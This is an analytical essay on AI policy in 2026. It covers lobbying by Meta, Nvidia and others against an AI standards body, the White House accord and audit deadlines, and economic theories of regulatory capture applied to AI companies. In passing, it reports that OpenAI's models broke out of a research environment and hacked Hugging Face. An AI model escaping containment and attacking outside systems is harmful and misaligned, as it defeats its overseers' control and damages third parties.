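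He still wanted the government to take some action, including keeping export controls on chips to slow foreign competitors and easing restrictions on the data American developers can use for training. Meta was also working against state AI rules. In September 2025 it launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars through it to support state candidates friendly to AI development.

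### The executive order and the export controls

Before he published the essay, Zuckerberg had reportedly helped delay a review of new models. In May 2026 the White House planned an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful models but no licensing regime. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, persuaded the White House to call it off. All three spoke with Trump between the evening before the planned signing and the morning of 21 May, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

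Musk called the story false and said he still did not know what was in the order, as The Standard's *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* reported. The same article reported that Sacks worried a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Two months later, Hassabis proposed that a voluntary review become mandatory.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It lets the government vet the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, instead counts the 30 days back from when a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may happen before public release. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

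The White House then refused to publish the framework it would use to evaluate models, Fortune reported in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, a group of organizations asked for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it to write its own rules.

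Although the review was voluntary, the government soon showed it could take a model off the market. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules, and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

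The government blocked a release, a power Amodei wanted it to have, but without the safeguards he had asked for. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". It is probably the best practical argument for his plan or Amodei's, because it suggests that without a regulator, an official may still be able to block releases by letter.

### The lobbying against a standards body

For a few weeks Hassabis's idea seemed likely to become policy. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization covering the most advanced AI companies, but the draft stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September the White House was considering either a body like FINRA or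 a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

Zuckerberg raised his concerns about the regulator in a phone call with Trump in the week of 17 August. Trump started the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan outright, according to an unnamed official cited in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. Appointing such people might have mattered as much as stopping the plan, since a regulator run by people who dislike regulation is unlikely to block much.

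On 17 September, the Wall Street Journal reported a broader campaign. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had each told Trump that the body could concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to 정's (2026) Korean summary of the report, *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. They preferred to keep the existing rules, and the White House did not pursue the plan. Their worry was reasonable, since the leading laboratories would help write the first tests. But Zuckerberg and Musk run competing laboratories, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to build quickly.

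It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because the White House was already divided. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted stronger oversight, while Sacks wanted as little as possible. Trump thought that slowing AI down would help China and that the government's existing powers were enough.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House for a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board members doing some of the checking, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.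 Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", and the text mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum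 standards are in place, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all asked for outside scrutiny, and they got a weakened version of it. The companies will hire auditors, but no law requires them to or penalizes a company that ignores what its auditor finds. Hassabis proposed a voluntary 30-day review run by a standards body, but one run by the government already existed under the June order. His proposal for that body failed, and the mandatory tests failed with it. Amodei did not get a law that lets the government block dangerous models.

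Zuckerberg came closest to getting what he wanted. No general rule delays American releases, and the accord's board committees resemble the arrangement he had announced for Meta seven weeks earlier. But the commitments with deadlines do not include his plan for sharing unfinished models. The June export controls also showed that the government can still stop a release when it chooses.

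## Were these calls attempts at regulatory capture?

When Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang told Trump that a standards body could concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they used an argument that critics had made against Zuckerberg in 2019. The argument comes from an economic theory about half a century old.

### How a firm can gain from regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry with enough political power could ask for money, but new firms would enter the market and share the subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

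An industry can also use rules against a different industry. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler also compared weight limits across the states and found stricter limits where railroad hauls were short and trucks were a greater threat. His claim that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it was too sweeping, and a later assessment on ProMarket lists this first among the article's weaknesses.

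Salop and Scheffman's "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) shows when a dominant firm can profit from a cost that it also bears. If smaller rivals pay more to produce each extra unit, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, and unlike in a price war, it doesn't have to lose money first. In the model, the price rises by the rivals' extra cost per unit multiplied by 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × r)), where s is the dominant firm's market share, and d and r measure how strongly demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. If s is one half, d is 1 and r is 2, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost, so the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that.

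Safety audits and published safety plans are mostly fixed costs, which don't make each extra unit more expensive. They help a dominant firm by driving out small rivals or discouraging new ones. Suppose a rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion, but 25 per cent for a firm with $20 million, which would probably close it. Exempting firms with revenue below $500 million would spare the small firm. A firm right at the threshold would pay 1 per cent, which it could probably bear, although that is still twenty times the largest firm's share.

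Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an explanation of how such rules win public support. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the stores are shut. Politicians can please both groups while talking only about morals. The theory explains why the law passes but doesn't show whether it is a good law.

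### Exclusion and delay

Critics of Zuckerberg and Altman often conflate two accusations. One is that the executive wants rules that keep rivals out. The other is that he wants credit for asking to be regulated while real rules arrive late, weakened or not at all.

Two days after Zuckerberg's op-ed, Gillespie (2019) accused Facebook of using regulation to exclude competitors in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. He had good evidence from 2018, when Zuckerberg told Congress that large companies have the resources to follow more rules, but that complying might be harder "for a smaller company just getting started". Gillespie concluded that the technology giants were happy to be regulated because it would protect their positions. The remark shows that Zuckerberg understood this effect, but not that he wanted it, and if he did, it would have been unwise to point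 it out to Congress.

In 2023 Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* tied the timing of Altman's request to a Google engineer's internal memo, which had become public a few weeks before the Senate hearing. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source models. Techdirt thought Altman wanted a license to supply the protection that the technology did not. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote on Hardcore Software that a well-placed company that begs for regulation is attempting capture, most likely out of hubris, because it believes it has a huge lead and knows where the technology is going. Sinofsky thought such companies are usually wrong about the direction. AT&T, for example, kept long-distance calls in its 1982 antitrust settlement and treated mobile phones as an afterthought.

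David Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his claim that Amodei was using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. A "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would leave models in long queues for testing.

The idea behind the delay charge is older than any of these companies. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a railroad regulator. He wrote that the regulator satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A Washington Examiner editorial excerpted by the John Locke Foundation came close to making this charge against Facebook. It said that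 big companies lobby for costly rules to drive out competitors and "earn plaudits as a responsible capitalist" along the way. The clearest statement of the charge against OpenAI is still the 2024 letter in which Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed.

A company that wants to use regulation to exclude rivals should press for expensive, binding rules, resist exemptions for small firms and keep supporting a bill as it nears passage. A company that wants to delay regulation should praise it in general, object to the bill at hand and prefer voluntary commitments or some future law. It has little reason to care how the rules treat small firms. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 request for relief from state laws look much more like delay. But its opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence against exclusion, because the bill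 covered only very large models and would have given OpenAI little protection from small rivals.

A company may also oppose a regulation and later support it. Facebook may have done so with the Honest Ads Act, which its lobbyists reportedly resisted at first but Zuckerberg endorsed once compliance was cheap. In 1992, the economist Kip Viscusi described a similar shift in the textile industry. Once large firms met a standard for cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it, presumably because the cost of compliance now deterred newcomers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that inertia or public support for the standard could explain equally well why the firms stopped asking. Facebook's change of position also has another possible explanation, since Zuckerberg first endorsed the bill by name just before he had to testify to Congress.

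### How well the replies hold up

The usual answer to the charge that these proposals shut out competitors is that they exempt small companies. Amodei gave the fullest version on X in August 2026. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53 and to Anthropic's support for stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He also favored pacing AI development by restraining only the very best models. This would let others catch up, which a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to want. He added that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

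Exemptions for small firms are good evidence against capture, but they aren't conclusive. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Stigler still counted the scheme as regulation for the industry's benefit, because it kept out foreign oil and cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Small firms have political influence, so they often get favorable terms within a system that protects the whole industry. Legislators can also lower an exemption threshold later, and an incumbent's most dangerous rival is often a company that has just grown past it. In the invented example, such a company pays a fee of only 1 per cent of its revenue, but a long wait for testing could cost it far more.

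Many people who want AI rules have no AI company to protect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn notes that this is less true since California passed its law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. So the case for rules doesn't depend on trusting Altman or Amodei. But Yandle's bootleggers also had sincere allies, and did better because of them, so Russell's support bears on the merits of regulation but not on an executive's motives.

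Meta and Nvidia fought the standards body, which looks like a stronger reply to the capture charge because regulation is supposed to protect incumbents like them. But rules can hurt some firms more than others. Stigler's railroads were incumbents that used rules against another industry, and Salop and Scheffman cite a wage agreement that hurt small, labor-intensive firms more than the dominant ones. Testing before release could similarly do more harm to a company that is trying to catch up, or that publishes open-weight models, than to the current leaders. Meta's opposition is therefore compatible with the exclusion charge, but a company that simply dislikes rules would be expected to oppose them too. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because companies make them when it suits their interests.

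Another defense is that competition between laboratories can give a company an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone. The company may believe that its models need more testing and still release them quickly, because a rival would otherwise take its customers. Zuckerberg's claim that even a two-month lead is very valuable supports this argument, although he drew the opposite conclusion from it. But a company can take some safety measures without such a rule. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

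More importantly, this defense only covers requests for rules that would hold competitors back. That includes Amodei's and Hassabis's plans, but not the voluntary partnership that OpenAI proposed in 2025, which a competitor could have declined to join. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the defense, since the bill would have bound its competitors too.

OpenAI has a better answer to the charge of delay, because a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. In 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding audits. Its preference for federal over state rules is harder to judge. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal agencies used preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s to free national banks and federally chartered savings institutions from state mortgage laws. Replacing many state rules with one federal rule can be sensible, but it can also remove strict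 rules and put little in their place.

A selfish motive does not make a rule bad. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: established companies can afford drug approval more easily than small innovators, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many small banks to exit. Kahn makes the same point with restaurants. Chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its residents are better off with the rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "weak capture" for regulation that an industry has distorted but that still leaves the public better off than no regulation. The remedy is then to repair the rules rather than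 abolish them. Rules that executives sincerely ask for may likewise turn out badly.

### What happened after the GDPR, and what the experts feared

Facebook's request for more privacy laws like the GDPR is the easiest to test, because the EU already had the law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent.

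Part of the increase came from larger relative shares for suppliers that Facebook and Google owned. Johnson and Shriver's early slides on the study, *Data minimization & concentration*, suggest possible reasons: larger firms have more resources for compliance, and large suppliers may have better products and comply better with the law. Overall, the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among suppliers of advertising, which was Facebook's business.

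The GDPR did help Facebook relative to smaller suppliers, at least for a time, and Zuckerberg asked for more such laws ten months after enforcement began. In the Facebook case, this is the best evidence for the charge that the company sought regulation to exclude competitors. But Facebook had lobbied against the GDPR while the EU was writing it, so it hardly designed the law to hurt them. At most, it learned later that the law burdened it less than its rivals.

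For AI, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts in the United States and Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that companies were not seeking protection from competition because they had not yet managed to commercialize their products. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

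Another interviewee said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. But Crombie and Nicastro, writing for Econlib, argued that the cost of building models already makes entry difficult and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". The interviewee is probably right about companies that want to build the very largest models. A license could still matter to a rival just behind the frontier that spends less, if the licensing threshold were low enough to cover it.

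In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts also named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, for example by presenting their own voluntary safety policies as the natural starting point for a law. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and mentioned companies withholding or selecting information in nine. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that lawmakers in a hurry to regulate AI have to rely on the dominant companies for expertise. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little while competitors have to catch up. Zuckerberg's requests on content and elections fit that description. Wei and colleagues also found that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Most interviewees nevertheless thought the industry had not captured US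 AI policy at that point. With so few interviews, the counts are a rough guide to what specialists worried about in early 2024.

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports published around three global AI summits. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, ranging from lobbying to disregard for existing law. The most common argument against rules, which appeared in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. This argument is closer to delaying rules than to using them to exclude competitors. A company can make it honestly, and sometimes correctly, so its appearance in an article is not evidence of capture. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases before they discussed their differences. The study also does not try to measure how much capture occurs.

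*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly for fear of capture. But it concedes that technology companies in recent decades have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for new rules that shield them from competition, and have more often exploited existing ones. This concession carries some weight because it weakens the paper's own case.

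### Applying a standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily, and they set three requirements for showing it. First, the accuser must say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong. Second, policy must have shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Third, the industry must have intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough. An attempt at capture can fail, so to show an attempt, the accuser need only meet the first requirement and show that the company intentionally sought such a shift.

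Facebook's 2019 requests do not meet this standard. Congress enacted none of them, and the EU's later laws put the heaviest duties on the largest platforms. The GDPR gave Facebook a benefit it had not sought. Facebook's early lobbying on the Honest Ads Act is a better candidate for regulatory capture. If the public interest requires that voters can see who paid for a political ad, the congressional aides' accounts are good evidence that Facebook tried to obstruct that interest. They don't show that the lobbying killed the bill, which also failed to pass after Zuckerberg endorsed it. Meta also campaigned for app-store laws that put much of the work on Apple and Google, and several states passed them. Whether these laws harm the public is still disputed.

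Altman's licensing plan never became law, so it was at most an attempt at capture. Techdirt inferred his intention from the timing and from what OpenAI stood to gain, which is the kind of inference that Carpenter and Moss reject. Altman's repeated requests to spare small companies are evidence against that intention. The evidence of capture is stronger for the EU's AI Act, because OpenAI's white paper shows what the company wanted and the Parliament's text moved in that direction. But an accuser would still have to show that treating general-purpose models as high-risk would have served the public better.

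Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies weaken regulation instead of acquiring it. They think the label fits less easily when elected politicians make the decision, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI's written proposal of March 2025, which offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state AI laws, comes closest to an attempt at corrosive capture. Some of the hundreds of state bills were probably bad, and relief from those would not have harmed the public. The charge is more convincing for the laws on severe risks, because voluntary cooperation would have replaced legal duties.
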